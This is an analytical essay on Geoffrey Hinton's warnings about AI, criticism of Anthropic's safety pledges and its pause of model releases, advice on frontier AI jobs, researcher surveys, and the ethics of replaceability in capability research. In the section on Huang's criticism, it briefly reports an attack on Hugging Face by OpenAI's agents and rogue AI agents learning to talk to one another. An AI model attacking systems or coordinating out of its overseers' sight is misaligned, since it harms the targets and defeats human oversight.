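Speaking only for himself, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic had given a similar reason for caution about pausing. If a company had clear signs that a very powerful model had harmful goals, he would stop. In the more likely case, where nobody is sure, he would ask what a pause would accomplish. It might shock governments into acting, or people might laugh at the "doomers" while everyone else carried on.

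This is a sensible way to decide, but it weakens the case for having a careful company at the frontier. If Anthropic will stop only when its rivals do, it may behave much as they would in an uncertain emergency. The benefit of its presence would have to come from what it does beforehand, such as research and warnings. Carlsmith accepts some of this, and is wary of any defence of Anthropic that depends on its taking a step that would do it severe commercial damage.

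Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the industry, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety". In comments the institute reproduced, she objected that even the company's first policy had focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harm, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

Other companies have retreated too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. The index also gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which supports Anthropic's claim that it matters which companies lead. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, and that letting a handful of firms decide in private what is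 safe for everyone else is also risky (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a signed criticism of the company. According to the statement, Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". The statement accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

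The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) fairly presents the signatories as a rare coalition. Nate Soares and Holly Elmore signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who leads a movement that wants AI as fast as possible, and Christopher Kutz, the philosopher who wrote about the bombing of Dresden. Hinton is not among the 90 or so people the organisers name on the statement's website. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, quotes Dan Hendrycks as saying that the signatories "disagree on almost everything" but all see the danger in a company that identifies its own dominance with the greater good.

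That disagreement limits what a researcher can learn from the statement. Soares thinks nobody should build superintelligence, so he thinks no company working on it could be safe. Someone who wants AI sooner may object mainly to the lobbying. Both think Anthropic does not deserve its reputation, but they would give its staff opposite advice. The statement also does not say that Anthropic is worse than its rivals. According to its introduction, the organisers singled the company out because it presents itself as the safe one.

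Anthropic had already answered the charge about lobbying in Cimino's explanation of the draft bill. Its most relevant action since the statement came on 30 November, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development. The pause is some evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety without a binding promise. But the signatories' complaint was about the race to build self-improving AI, and a company that stops releasing models can still train them and use them in its own research.

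### Pay and shares

A researcher who decides that her work at a frontier company does more good than harm usually has a great deal of money at stake in that decision. 80,000 Hours warns of "golden handcuffs", high pay that keeps some people in a job after they have concluded that they should leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial incentives to make departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it. According to a summary in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion among effective altruists, Anthropic put similar clauses into some severance agreements and dropped them only after the criticism of OpenAI.

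Carlsmith accepted shares when he joined the company and admits that they create a conflict of interest. He tries to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose their value. The company also agreed that he may write about AI without its approval, except about his own work there. One critic told him that nobody who judges whether a model is safe should stand to lose a fortune by saying it isn't.

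Some of Anthropic's staff have pledged much of their equity to charity. This removes part of the selfish motive, but a donor who expects to save many lives with her shares may want the price to rise even more. A better answer is that colleagues may take a warning more seriously from someone who owns the same shares. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, said in September that the chance of extinction within a decade is over 10 per cent and that the company has no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Money had evidently not made him optimistic, although it could still have affected his decision to stay.

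### Advice on frontier jobs

80,000 Hours sums up its advice as "it's complicated". It last revised the guide substantially in August 2024, well before Anthropic dropped its pledge. When announcing that revision, 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) said the previous year's events had made them more concerned about such jobs.

The guide recommends safety research, some policy work and protecting model weights from theft. It suggests avoiding most other jobs, including sales, personnel and training stronger models, because they help the company move faster. It makes an exception for people who trust the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about their success. It advises anyone who takes a job to stay ready to quit and to watch for managers who try to move them from safety to other work.

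Some people take capability jobs so that they can do better safety research later. One adviser surveyed by 80,000 Hours pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended a leading AI conference in 2021, so one more researcher would add very little to capabilities but might learn things that help safety a lot. 80,000 Hours is wary of this argument because people can use it to justify almost anything. The argument also applies much better to a beginner than to a senior researcher, who has already learned most of what the job can teach.

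80,000 Hours discloses a conflict of interest in the advice. Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The guide is critical enough of frontier companies that this does not seem to have distorted it much. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* urges people already at these companies to use their "rare expertise and influence" while they have it. Its examples include employees who questioned OpenAI's political activities from inside and others who left for government or independent research.

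### Moving to safety research

The obvious compromise for a capability researcher persuaded by both sides is to move to safety research at her current employer. She would have better access to the models there than at a university.

However, some safety research also advances capabilities. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Christiano helped develop it as a safety technique, but 80,000 Hours says it has arguably sped up the whole field.

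Christiano defended the technique in 2023, arguing that researchers need basic solutions before they can work on harder problems. He also argued that avoiding the technique would have hidden what the models could do, making progress slower at first and more abrupt later. This is the overhang argument applied to knowledge instead of chips. Critics can reply that the world might have used those slower years well. The two sides probably still disagree because nobody can observe what would have happened without the technique.

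Researchers who adjust models after their main training can no longer assume that they contribute little to capabilities. In a 2024 guide that tries to separate more harmful work from less harmful work, 80,000 Hours says that training larger models on more data probably contributes most to progress, and that adjusting a model after its main training contributes less. A month later, OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its improved reasoning to reinforcement learning after the main training.

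A better test is whether capability teams would want a researcher's results. They would want a method that makes a model follow complicated instructions, but would have less use for a test that detects deception, a stronger sandbox or a way to protect weights from theft. Researchers can also do some of this work outside the companies, at organisations such as Apollo Research or the UK's AI Security Institute, though usually with less access to unreleased models.

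Even a test for deception can speed up a model's release if the company is waiting for evidence that the model is safe. Anthropic's safety researchers may now be in this position, since their progress could help the company resume releases. An earlier release does no harm if the safeguards work, but the researchers have a reason to insist on being free to say if they don't.

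## How the AI safety community has received Hinton's position

People who had worried for years that AI could cause human extinction mostly welcomed Hinton when he left Google in May 2023. They have also criticised him, chiefly for calling AI unstoppable and for how he excuses his own part in developing it. Critics of the technology industry, who tend to care more about the harm AI does now, have been harsher.

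### The welcome in 2023

Shai (2023) shared the news on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, under the title *Geoff Hinton Quits Google*. One commenter said Hinton was suddenly "the most high profile and credible public voice on AI risk" and wanted people who work on alignment to coordinate their message with him. Another noted that Yudkowsky had approached Hinton on Twitter almost at once. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly round-up of AI news, put Hinton's name in the title of that week's issue.

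Sceptics could no longer dismiss talk of extinction by pointing out that Yudkowsky had never built a leading AI system, because Hinton had. At the end of the month, Hinton signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told The New York Times that many people wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when many researchers privately had the same concerns.

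It is hard to say how much of this change was due to Hinton. ChatGPT had been available for six months, GPT-4 had come out in March, and Bengio and more than a thousand others had already signed the pause letter. But the LessWrong commenters, who had long been trying to get others to listen, clearly thought his departure mattered.

Effective altruists have since argued about how far Hinton's authority extends. One pointed out that a person can think AI is a serious danger within 20 years and still think Yudkowsky does not understand the technology. Hinton had commented on the general danger, which both men fear, and not on Yudkowsky's technical competence. That seems right, and a similar caution applies to Hinton's views on politics, because a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks does not make him an authority on whether the United States and China could agree to slow down.

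### "It cannot be stopped"

A slowdown needs several companies or countries to act together, and each is more likely to join if it expects the others to. Someone as famous as Hinton may therefore make a slowdown less likely by saying it will never happen.

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, had made a broader version of this objection in December 2022, in the LessWrong essay "Let's think about slowing down AI". She thought people who feared AI had dismissed slowing it down without trying very hard to find out whether it was possible. When Hinton left Google, one effective altruist recommended another essay, about the physicist Leo Szilard and the military analyst Daniel Ellsberg. Both had worked on nuclear weapons policy believing that their country was in a close race, and both later learned that the other side was much further behind than they had feared.

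Whether Hinton's pessimism does any harm depends on what the companies want. Suppose a company values a joint slowdown at 4, racing while its rivals slow down at 3, a race among all of them at 2, and slowing down alone at 0. Its best choice is to slow down if it thinks its rivals are more than two-thirds likely to do the same. A discouraging forecast that lowered its estimate from 70 to 60 per cent would therefore lead it to race. But if it valued racing while its rivals slow down at 5, it would race whatever it expected them to do, and Hinton's forecast would make no difference.

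In 2023 Hinton evidently thought the companies were in the second position, but some of their own staff think they may be in the first. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter on slowing AI, wrote that companies are under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for a joint slowdown. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Presumably he meant that companies need to know their rivals are worried too. The conditional pledge in *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* applies the same idea to individuals.

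Hinton could answer that he was giving his honest opinion, and that a scientist should not pretend to be hopeful just because hope is useful. He also wanted restraint, even though he did not expect it, and told The New York Times in 2023 that companies should not scale AI up further "until they have understood whether they can control it".

This is a reasonable defence of the forecast, but not of his refusal to sign the pause letter. Signing would not have committed him to predicting success. The criticism applied most strongly in February 2024, when he said that slowing down would not solve the problem. It has applied much less since he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025. He still says AI development won't stop, but he now publicly supports people who are trying to restrain it.

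### The "normal excuse"

Another commenter on Shai's post objected to Hinton's consolation that somebody else would have done his work. The commenter wrote that Hinton is one of the few people who "definitely does not get to say" this. The commenter didn't explain why, but the most natural reading is that most AI researchers are easy to replace, while Hinton kept working on neural networks for decades when most of the field ignored them.

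Hinton's best reply is that others had found the mathematics of backpropagation before him and that he has never claimed to be irreplaceable. He called the argument an excuse himself, so the commenter was partly repeating Hinton's criticism.

The welcome and the objection appeared under the same post, and they are connected. People found Hinton's warning credible largely because he had done so much to create the technology. If a hundred others could have taken his place, he would still know a great deal about AI, but his change of heart would be less remarkable. His admirers can't give him full credit as an inventor and also accept that his absence would have delayed the field by only a week or two.

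### Speaking after he had left

Hinton was 75 when he began to warn the public, and he had little left to lose. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported his statement on Twitter that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google". A critic could reply that younger researchers had already spoken out at greater risk to their careers.

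Meredith Whittaker, president of the non-profit messaging service Signal, made this criticism in Fast Company that month. She had helped organise protests by Google employees before leaving the company in 2019. She called Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" and said he had not supported Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell when they took real risks at a much earlier stage of their careers.

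Gebru and Mitchell led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 they and colleagues wrote a paper about the dangers of large language models, including bias and energy use. Google wanted Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She set conditions for staying, and the company ended her employment that December. Google called this a resignation, while she said it had fired her. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later. Hinton was working at Google at the time.

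CNN asked Hinton in May 2023 whether he should have supported them. He said that it is easier to speak out after leaving a company, and that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines taking over. Whittaker found this stunning. She said that the present harms of AI fall most heavily on groups such as black people, women and workers in insecure jobs, and can be existential for them.

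Whittaker complained that Hinton had not defended colleagues who criticised their employer. Hinton is right that human extinction would be worse than a biased language model, but he could have defended them while thinking their concerns less serious than his own. He left Google because he thought an employee could not speak freely about AI. Gebru's dismissal more than two years earlier was good evidence for that view.

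Hinton has a better answer to the charge that he kept quiet about extinction. Brown reports that he left partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. If he came to see the danger as urgent only shortly before he resigned, he had not been hiding it for long. But his conversation with Bostrom in 2015 shows that he had thought about the danger much earlier. When he resigned, a LessWrong commenter linked to the New Yorker profile and concluded, charitably, "Hinton seems to be more responsible now!"

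### A higher private estimate

Hinton usually puts the existential risk from AI at 10 to 20 per cent, but his own estimate is higher. In a 2024 video he said, "I actually think that the risk is more than 50%". He explained that he does not usually say so because other people think the risk is lower, and that 10 to 20 per cent takes into account the opinions of everyone he knows.

Someone who wants the public to take AI seriously may feel that Hinton has been playing down the danger. When a Nobel laureate says "10 to 20 per cent", listeners will naturally assume this is his own judgment, and the difference between an unlikely disaster and a probable one is large.

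In Hinton's defence, it is sensible to adjust an opinion when equally well-informed people disagree. Effective altruists distinguish a person's "independent impression", based on the arguments alone, from their "all-things-considered" view, which also accounts for what others believe. Hinton's public number is an all-things-considered view. In October 2023, researchers surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and the median respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 5 per cent. As an illustration, if Hinton started at 50 per cent and averaged his view with that median, he would have to give his own opinion a weight of only a little over a fifth to reach 15 per cent. That would be quite deferential, though he has not described any such calculation.

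Hinton should say whether each number is his own estimate or one adjusted for other experts' views. Otherwise anyone who averages experts' estimates will count the other experts twice, once directly and once through Hinton, and will give too little weight to his own view. In October 2026 he said he saw a 1 per cent chance of destruction. He has now given figures that differ by a factor of 50, and it would be unwise to rely on any of them.

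### Jensen Huang on his predictions

In September 2026, Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, attacked Hinton's record on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast. Constantin reports that he said "All of his predictions have been wrong" and "Enough predictions."

In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. The ten years ended in November 2026, and hospitals still train radiologists. LessWrong readers were already arguing about this prediction when Hinton left Google. One thought he had been mostly right about the technology, which could beat the average radiologist at many tasks, but completely wrong about its effect on the profession. Another pointed out that radiologists do much more than look at pictures.

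Hinton's other well-known errors, by contrast, underestimated AI progress, such as his 2015 forecast that human-level AI would not arrive before 2070. So his record suggests that he overestimates how fast people will adopt AI and underestimates how fast it improves. This gives Huang little reason to relax, because the danger Hinton describes depends mainly on how capable the systems become.

Huang is also plainly wrong to say "all". Hinton believed in neural networks when few others did, and he was right. His team trained AlexNet on two Nvidia chips, and Nvidia has since made an enormous amount of money selling chips for training neural networks.

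Hinton replied in October with his comparison of AI to a bus that might crash. He also told the Guardian that a few years earlier people had dismissed as science fiction the idea of rogue AI agents that learn to talk to one another, "and it's all happened". The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer gives him some support. It shows that at least one warning that sounded far-fetched came true, though it does not show that AI will take over. In the same interview with Klein, Huang said that AI companies that lack control of their systems should not release them. Hinton could agree, and his proposal to license models before release would let a regulator enforce that rule.

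### Yoshua Bengio

People who wish Hinton had done more can reasonably compare him with Yoshua Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner. Bengio wrote on his blog that he had signed the pause letter to alert the public to the need to slow down, whereas Hinton judged the letter by whether companies would obey it.

Two months later the BBC asked Bengio about his life's work. "You could say I feel lost," he answered, but he added that one has to keep going and encourage others to think about the problem. He said he would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had realised how fast AI would develop.

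Bengio's statement sounds very different from Hinton's "I would do the same again", but the two men were answering different questions. Bengio was saying what he would have done if he had known more, while Hinton says what he would do again with only the knowledge he had then. Hinton might well agree with Bengio if asked the same question, since he has said he wishes he had thought about safety earlier. Their feelings do seem to differ, since Bengio spoke of feeling lost and Hinton, in the same month, spoke of consoling himself.

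Their later work differs more. Hinton has mostly given talks and interviews, while Bengio turned his research to safety and led the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review backed by some 30 governments. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit with about $30 million in donations. It aims to build an AI that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. Such a system might check AI agents' plans and block dangerous ones.

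Age explains some of this. Bengio was 59 in 2023 and ran a large research group, so he had many years of work to redirect. As a professor in Montreal, he could also speak out without first leaving a company. Hinton was retiring, and his reputation could probably help the cause more than another few papers. But Bengio is the more useful example for a researcher in the middle of a career, because he gave up a line of capability research while he could still have pursued it.

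The two are now close allies. They signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence and the 2026 letter on containment. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) describes a September 2026 paper in which they joined scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic to warn of an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress that might begin once AI systems can do AI research and build better versions of themselves. The group urged governments to act before it starts.

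Hinton has also grown closer to the alignment researchers who welcomed him. In 2023 one effective altruist hoped that somebody could get him to talk to Paul Christiano for three hours or more. In November 2026 Christiano spoke at the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto named after Hinton. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that both men warned that the time left to solve alignment was shrinking quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban, so for them Hinton's turn towards a slowdown can only be a partial success.

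### What AI researchers say about the pace

Hinton's present view may now be the majority view among AI researchers. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier development. In the October 2023 survey, researchers were asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most hopeful for humanity, and slightly more chose a faster pace than a slower one. Opinion has probably moved since then, but the surveys don't prove it, because the new one concerned frontier development and the earlier one AI progress in general, and a person might want to slow only the first.

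A team at University College London ran a larger survey, which Tech Brew (2025) covered in April. More researchers rejected the idea of developing AI as fast as possible than accepted it, but those who rejected it did not necessarily agree with Hinton about extinction. People may want AI to slow down because of misinformation, lost jobs or the power of large companies. The team also asked researchers what worried them most about AI and concluded from the answers that existential risk was not a widespread concern, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*.

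In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), most safety researchers wanted artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly any mental task a person can) "eventually, but not soon". Fewer than a tenth of the 111 respondents worked on safety, so this result depends on about ten people. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed researchers at leading companies and universities. Most considered automating AI research one of the gravest risks, though academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company staff were.

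| Date | Respondents | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported November 2026 | AI researchers, in Sandle | Frontier development | More than half would slow or stop it |
| August and September 2025 | 25 leading researchers, in Field and colleagues | Most severe and urgent risks | 20 included automating AI research |
| Reported April 2025 | Over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries, in Tech Brew | Developing AI as fast as possible | About 40% against, 29% in favour |
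| February 2025 | 111 AI professionals, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | When to build artificial general intelligence | Safety researchers mostly "eventually, but not soon"; industry staff divided |
| October 2023 | 2,778 published AI researchers | Preferred pace over five years | 35% slower, 27% current speed, 38% faster |

In the London survey, researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely to want fast development and to expect more benefit than harm. Hinton is unusual in that he thinks AI will keep advancing whatever anyone does but wants it to advance more slowly. This may be why people on both sides misread him. Those who hear him say that AI can't be stopped may take him for an enthusiast, while his warning that it could kill everyone may lead others to expect him to tell researchers to quit.

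## Does it matter if one researcher refuses?

In 2023 Hinton consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would have done his work, and many people who build AI today could say the same. For a researcher deciding whether to do a piece of capability research, the replaceability argument runs as follows:

1. If she refuses, somebody else will do the work about as well and about as soon.
2. So her refusal will not make the outcome any better.
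3. It is permissible to do harmful work if refusing would not make the outcome any better.
4. So it is permissible for her to do it.

The first premise is a factual claim about hiring and how science progresses. The third is a moral claim that people who use the argument usually take for granted. According to the complicity argument, a researcher could have a duty to refuse even if she were entirely replaceable. And even if being replaceable would excuse her, she could be wrong that anyone would replace her.

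### George the chemist

Philosophers often test the moral premise on a case that Bernard Williams described in *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to go out to work, and their small children suffer for it. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older chemist isn't keen on such weapons either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job would go to another chemist who has no scruples and would probably advance the research faster.

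George therefore has a better excuse than the replaceability argument requires, because taking the job would make the outcome slightly better. Utilitarians judge an act by its effects on everyone's welfare, and Williams thought they would find it obvious that George should accept. He doubted that this was the right answer. In his view, they leave out the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does". They hold George just as responsible for anything he could have stopped his rival from doing as for his own experiments. George may then turn the job down if his rival is lazy, but has to spend his working life on weapons he hates if his rival is keen. Williams thought that a person who let other people's projects decide his actions in this way would lose his integrity.

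Williams did not think integrity always outweighs the good a person can do by taking part. In a companion case, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots the other one. Williams supposed that Jim should probably do it. A capability researcher who expects a slightly less careful person to replace her is closer to George than to Jim, unless she has grounds to think her own care could prevent a catastrophe.

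### Glover's weapons scientist

In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) defended the view that such cases should be judged by their consequences. If taking the weapons job really made no difference, he would not call it wrong. But he thought people conclude much too easily that what they do makes no difference, and he first distinguished two excuses that sound alike, "my part is tiny" and "somebody else would do it".

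Glover answers the first excuse with a story about a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit steals one villager's meal. The bandits feel guilty, so when they return a week later, each takes a single bean from every plate instead. Each plate holds a hundred beans, so the villagers go just as hungry, although no bandit has taken enough from anyone to be noticed. Glover concludes that when a harm is a matter of degree, each person who contributes is responsible for a fraction of it. He contrasts this with an election, where one more vote for a candidate who has already won does not change who wins.

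AI research is mostly like the beans example, since thousands of people each bring more capable systems slightly closer. A catastrophe might still depend on a sharp threshold, such as whether superintelligence arrives before anyone knows how to control it. But nobody knows where that threshold is, so each day of progress slightly raises the chance of reaching it too soon.

Glover answers the second excuse by arguing that refusing has side effects. A scientist who turns down the weapons job can look for more useful work, while the person who takes it was probably not choosing jobs by their usefulness. If he refuses on principle, colleagues who respect him may think less of weapons research. If he instead takes the job and plans to work slowly, he has to deceive his employer every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

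Glover admits that these effects will not always be large enough. A scientist with little influence, a large family to support and almost no chance of other work might be right to take the job. George is in nearly that position, and Williams also thought he was not prominent enough for his example to affect anyone. Researchers at frontier companies can usually find other well-paid work, and newspapers report it when they resign over safety. So both philosophers' reasons for ignoring side effects apply poorly to these researchers.

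Glover also warns against confusing judgments of an act with judgments of the person. People may admire a man whose horror of killing is so strong that he cannot do what Jim should do, and still think he decided wrongly. Similarly, a researcher's decision to resign can be brave and honest even if the work continues as if she had never left.

### A defence and an apology

William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, defends the argument in detail in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). He imagines a graduate called Sophie who could work as an engineer for a petrochemical company and give much of her salary to charity. If she declines, somebody else will take the post and the company will emit at least as much carbon dioxide. So nobody is worse off if she takes it, and the people her donations help are better off. He compares her to Oskar Schindler,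 who made munitions for the Nazis, ran his factories less efficiently than a replacement would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

In both examples the good comes from what the person does with the job, and being replaceable only removes an objection to taking it. A capability researcher who neither gives her salary away nor makes the work safer can claim only that she does no extra harm. If she deliberately ran her project badly, as Schindler did, she would have to live with the daily deceit that worried Glover.

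MacAskill does not extend his defence to careers he calls reprehensible, such as contract killing, partly because he thinks a morally sensitive person could hardly bring herself to do such work. A critic on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog objects that ordinary people have proved capable of it, as Hannah Arendt argued about the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann. The critic says MacAskill's argument would put no job off limits to someone who did no more harm in it than the next person would. MacAskill can answer that a contract killer intends his victim's death, whereas an engineer only foresees that her work may hurt people. This difference is real and would protect most AI researchers too, but relying on it means giving up the moral premise as stated above, because replaceability would then excuse only some kinds of harm.

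80,000 Hours, a charity that in its early days used the argument as a partial defence of harmful jobs, later apologised for making it sound too simple. Its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) explains that the argument shows only that a person's real effect is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller, and that half of a very large harm is still large. The employer may find nobody else at that salary, or the second-best candidate may be much worse than the best. The article also mentions the moral objection that it is wrong to shoot a man even if a hitman is about to shoot him anyway.

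Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, adds that some firms have no fixed number of posts and hire everyone who is good enough. When someone turns down such a firm, nobody is hired in her place, and the firm has one fewer employee.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented, to show how the parts of the factual premise fit together. Suppose a researcher advances her company's work by 10 days a year, so that without her, and without anyone in her place, the company would end the year 10 days further back. If she leaves, there is a 90 per cent chance that it hires somebody 80 per cent as productive. Her departure then costs the company, on average:

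10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8 days

Replaceability has cancelled 72 per cent of her effect, and the other 28 per cent remains.

That is the loss to one company. For anyone worried about superintelligence, the loss to the whole field matters more, and it depends on what the replacement would otherwise have been doing. The replacement leaves a gap wherever she came from, somebody else fills it and leaves another gap, and so on. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, a thesis by a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, calls this the "Iteration Effect". In the table, a replacement who comes from a rival company was also contributing 8 days a year there.

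| Where the replacement comes from | Capability research the whole field loses each year |
|---|---|
| Outside AI | 2.8 days |
| A rival company, which then hires from outside AI with the same chances | 4.8 days |
| A rival company, which does not fill the gap | 10 days |
| Safety research | 2.8 days, and safety research probably loses a person |

In the third row, the company replaces its researcher, but the field still loses everything she contributed because one fewer person is doing capability research. A longer chain of replacements does not change this unless someone new enters the field at the end of it. The last row should worry anyone who wants to resign for the sake of safety, although the researcher could make up for it by going into safety research herself.

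The delay in reaching superintelligence may be even shorter than the time lost to the field. If the leading company loses 10 days and a rival is 3 days behind, the rival gets there first and the delay is 3 days.

### When many refuse

Now suppose that 100 such researchers, spread over several companies, leave in the same year. Only 40 people as good as the replacement in the first example are available from outside AI. The loss is:

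1,000 − 40 × 8 = 680 days

This is 68 per cent of what the hundred would have contributed, compared with 28 per cent for one person leaving alone. Each of the first 40 departures removes 2 days, because a replacement is certain, while each of the other 60 removes all 10. A researcher's departure therefore has a larger effect, rather than a smaller one, when many colleagues have already left.

The argument weakens because its factual premise treats everyone else's choice as fixed. Each of the hundred researchers can truthfully say that the company would probably replace her if she alone left. But if they all left, the company could not replace them all, because there are only the same 40 people to fill their jobs. Governments make a similar argument about one another when they discuss a pause.

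It doesn't follow that one researcher can take credit for a share of the 680 days. Drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, Glover finds the question "What if everyone did that?" less useful than it sounds. An accurate description of her situation has to include the fact that somebody else would take the job if she refused, and the question then usually has the same answer as "What if she alone refuses?"

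She can count her influence on other people. Glover calls this effect a spiral, such as when a party that loses votes looks less worth voting for and so loses more. If every resignation led to an average of 0.5 more, one resignation would become two in total, counting the first. A conditional pledge would get a group to act together without anyone having to start a spiral alone. In the example, it would raise the average effect of leaving from 2.8 days to 6.8.

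The choice to refuse also raises a question of fairness. Glover accepts that someone who stops helping to push a car up a hill wrongs the others, because they have to push harder. He sees no such wrong in staying at home on election day when one's party is sure to win. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the paper, replies that unfairness can be bad even if it burdens nobody. This disagreement hardly matters for AI researchers, whose case is closer to the car. When some of them give up their salaries to slow the field, anyone who takes over their projects undoes part of that slowdown.

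### Testing "a week or two"

Hinton applies the factual premise to the past when he guesses that his absence would have delayed AI by a week or two. The history of the field allows a rough test of this guess, although nobody can rerun that history without him.

His guess is fairly accurate for the 1986 paper on backpropagation. Linnainmaa and Werbos had described the essentials years earlier. Yann LeCun published his own version in 1985, as a doctoral student in Paris, and an American, David Parker, wrote up another that year. Rumelhart, whom Hinton credits with the basic idea, would also have been there without Hinton. When so many people reach the same result at about the same time, losing one of them probably delays it by weeks or months. But someone also had to persuade the field to use the discovery. The mathematics had been in print since 1970, and hardly anyone had applied it to neural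 networks. The 1986 paper mattered because it showed, in a leading journal, that networks trained this way could form useful internal features that nobody had programmed.

AlexNet also had close predecessors. By 1989 LeCun had trained a network with the same general design to read handwritten digits. In 2011 Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland ran such networks on graphics chips and beat people at recognising traffic signs. AlexNet added scale and a result that other researchers could not ignore. Its error rate in the ImageNet challenge was about 15 per cent, while the runner-up's was about 26. The challenge was annual, so if the Toronto team had not entered in 2012, the field might not have had the same shock until 2013. A delay of several months to a year seems more likely than a week. Much of the credit belongs to Krizhevsky, who wrote the code,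 and to Sutskever, but both were Hinton's students and might have been working on something else without him.

The two-week guess looks least plausible when applied to his whole career. On the podcast *Machine Learning*, Hinton recalls that when he was at Edinburgh, nearly everyone there thought neural networks were nonsense, and he names only two exceptions, David Willshaw and Aaron Sloman. Funding for the field dried up twice, as the blogger Crosley notes. Hinton carried on, and from 2004 he led a Canadian research programme that supported Bengio, LeCun and others when few funders were interested. By 2009 two of his students had built a network that recognised fragments of speech slightly better than the best existing methods. During Nobel Week in Stockholm in December 2024, he said that this result changed the speech recognition community, according to *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton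 wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner*. He also said that his Boltzmann machines helped people who thought deep networks would never work see that they could. If that is true, his work advanced the field by much more than two weeks.

Hinton's own figures also suggest that his absence would have delayed the field by more than two weeks. Suppose that the hundred or so early researchers he mentioned to Zhao contributed equally for 30 years and that progress was proportional to their number. Losing one would have set the field back by 1 per cent of 30 years, or about three and a half months. For Hinton's absence to cause a delay of only two weeks, he would have to have contributed about an eighth as much as the average member of the group. This is hard to believe of someone who won both the Turing Award and a Nobel Prize for the work.

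The delay might have been shorter for two reasons. Some of the hundred were looking for the same things, so others would have found part of what he found. Neural networks also needed fast chips, which companies were developing for video games, and the huge collections of pictures and text that came with the internet. A field three years behind in 1995 might have caught up by the time the chips were ready. Crosley reads Hinton's "normal excuse" as a sign that he believed brain-like machines were inevitable, because that is how intelligence gets built. That may be right, but an inevitable technology can still be delayed by years.

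| Part of his work | Who was close behind | Likely delay without Hinton |
|---|---|---|
| The 1986 backpropagation paper | Rumelhart, LeCun, Parker | Weeks or months |
| AlexNet | Cireșan and colleagues, LeCun | Several months to a year |
| The whole career | Perhaps a hundred people, few of them as influential | Perhaps one to several years, some of which the field might have made up later |

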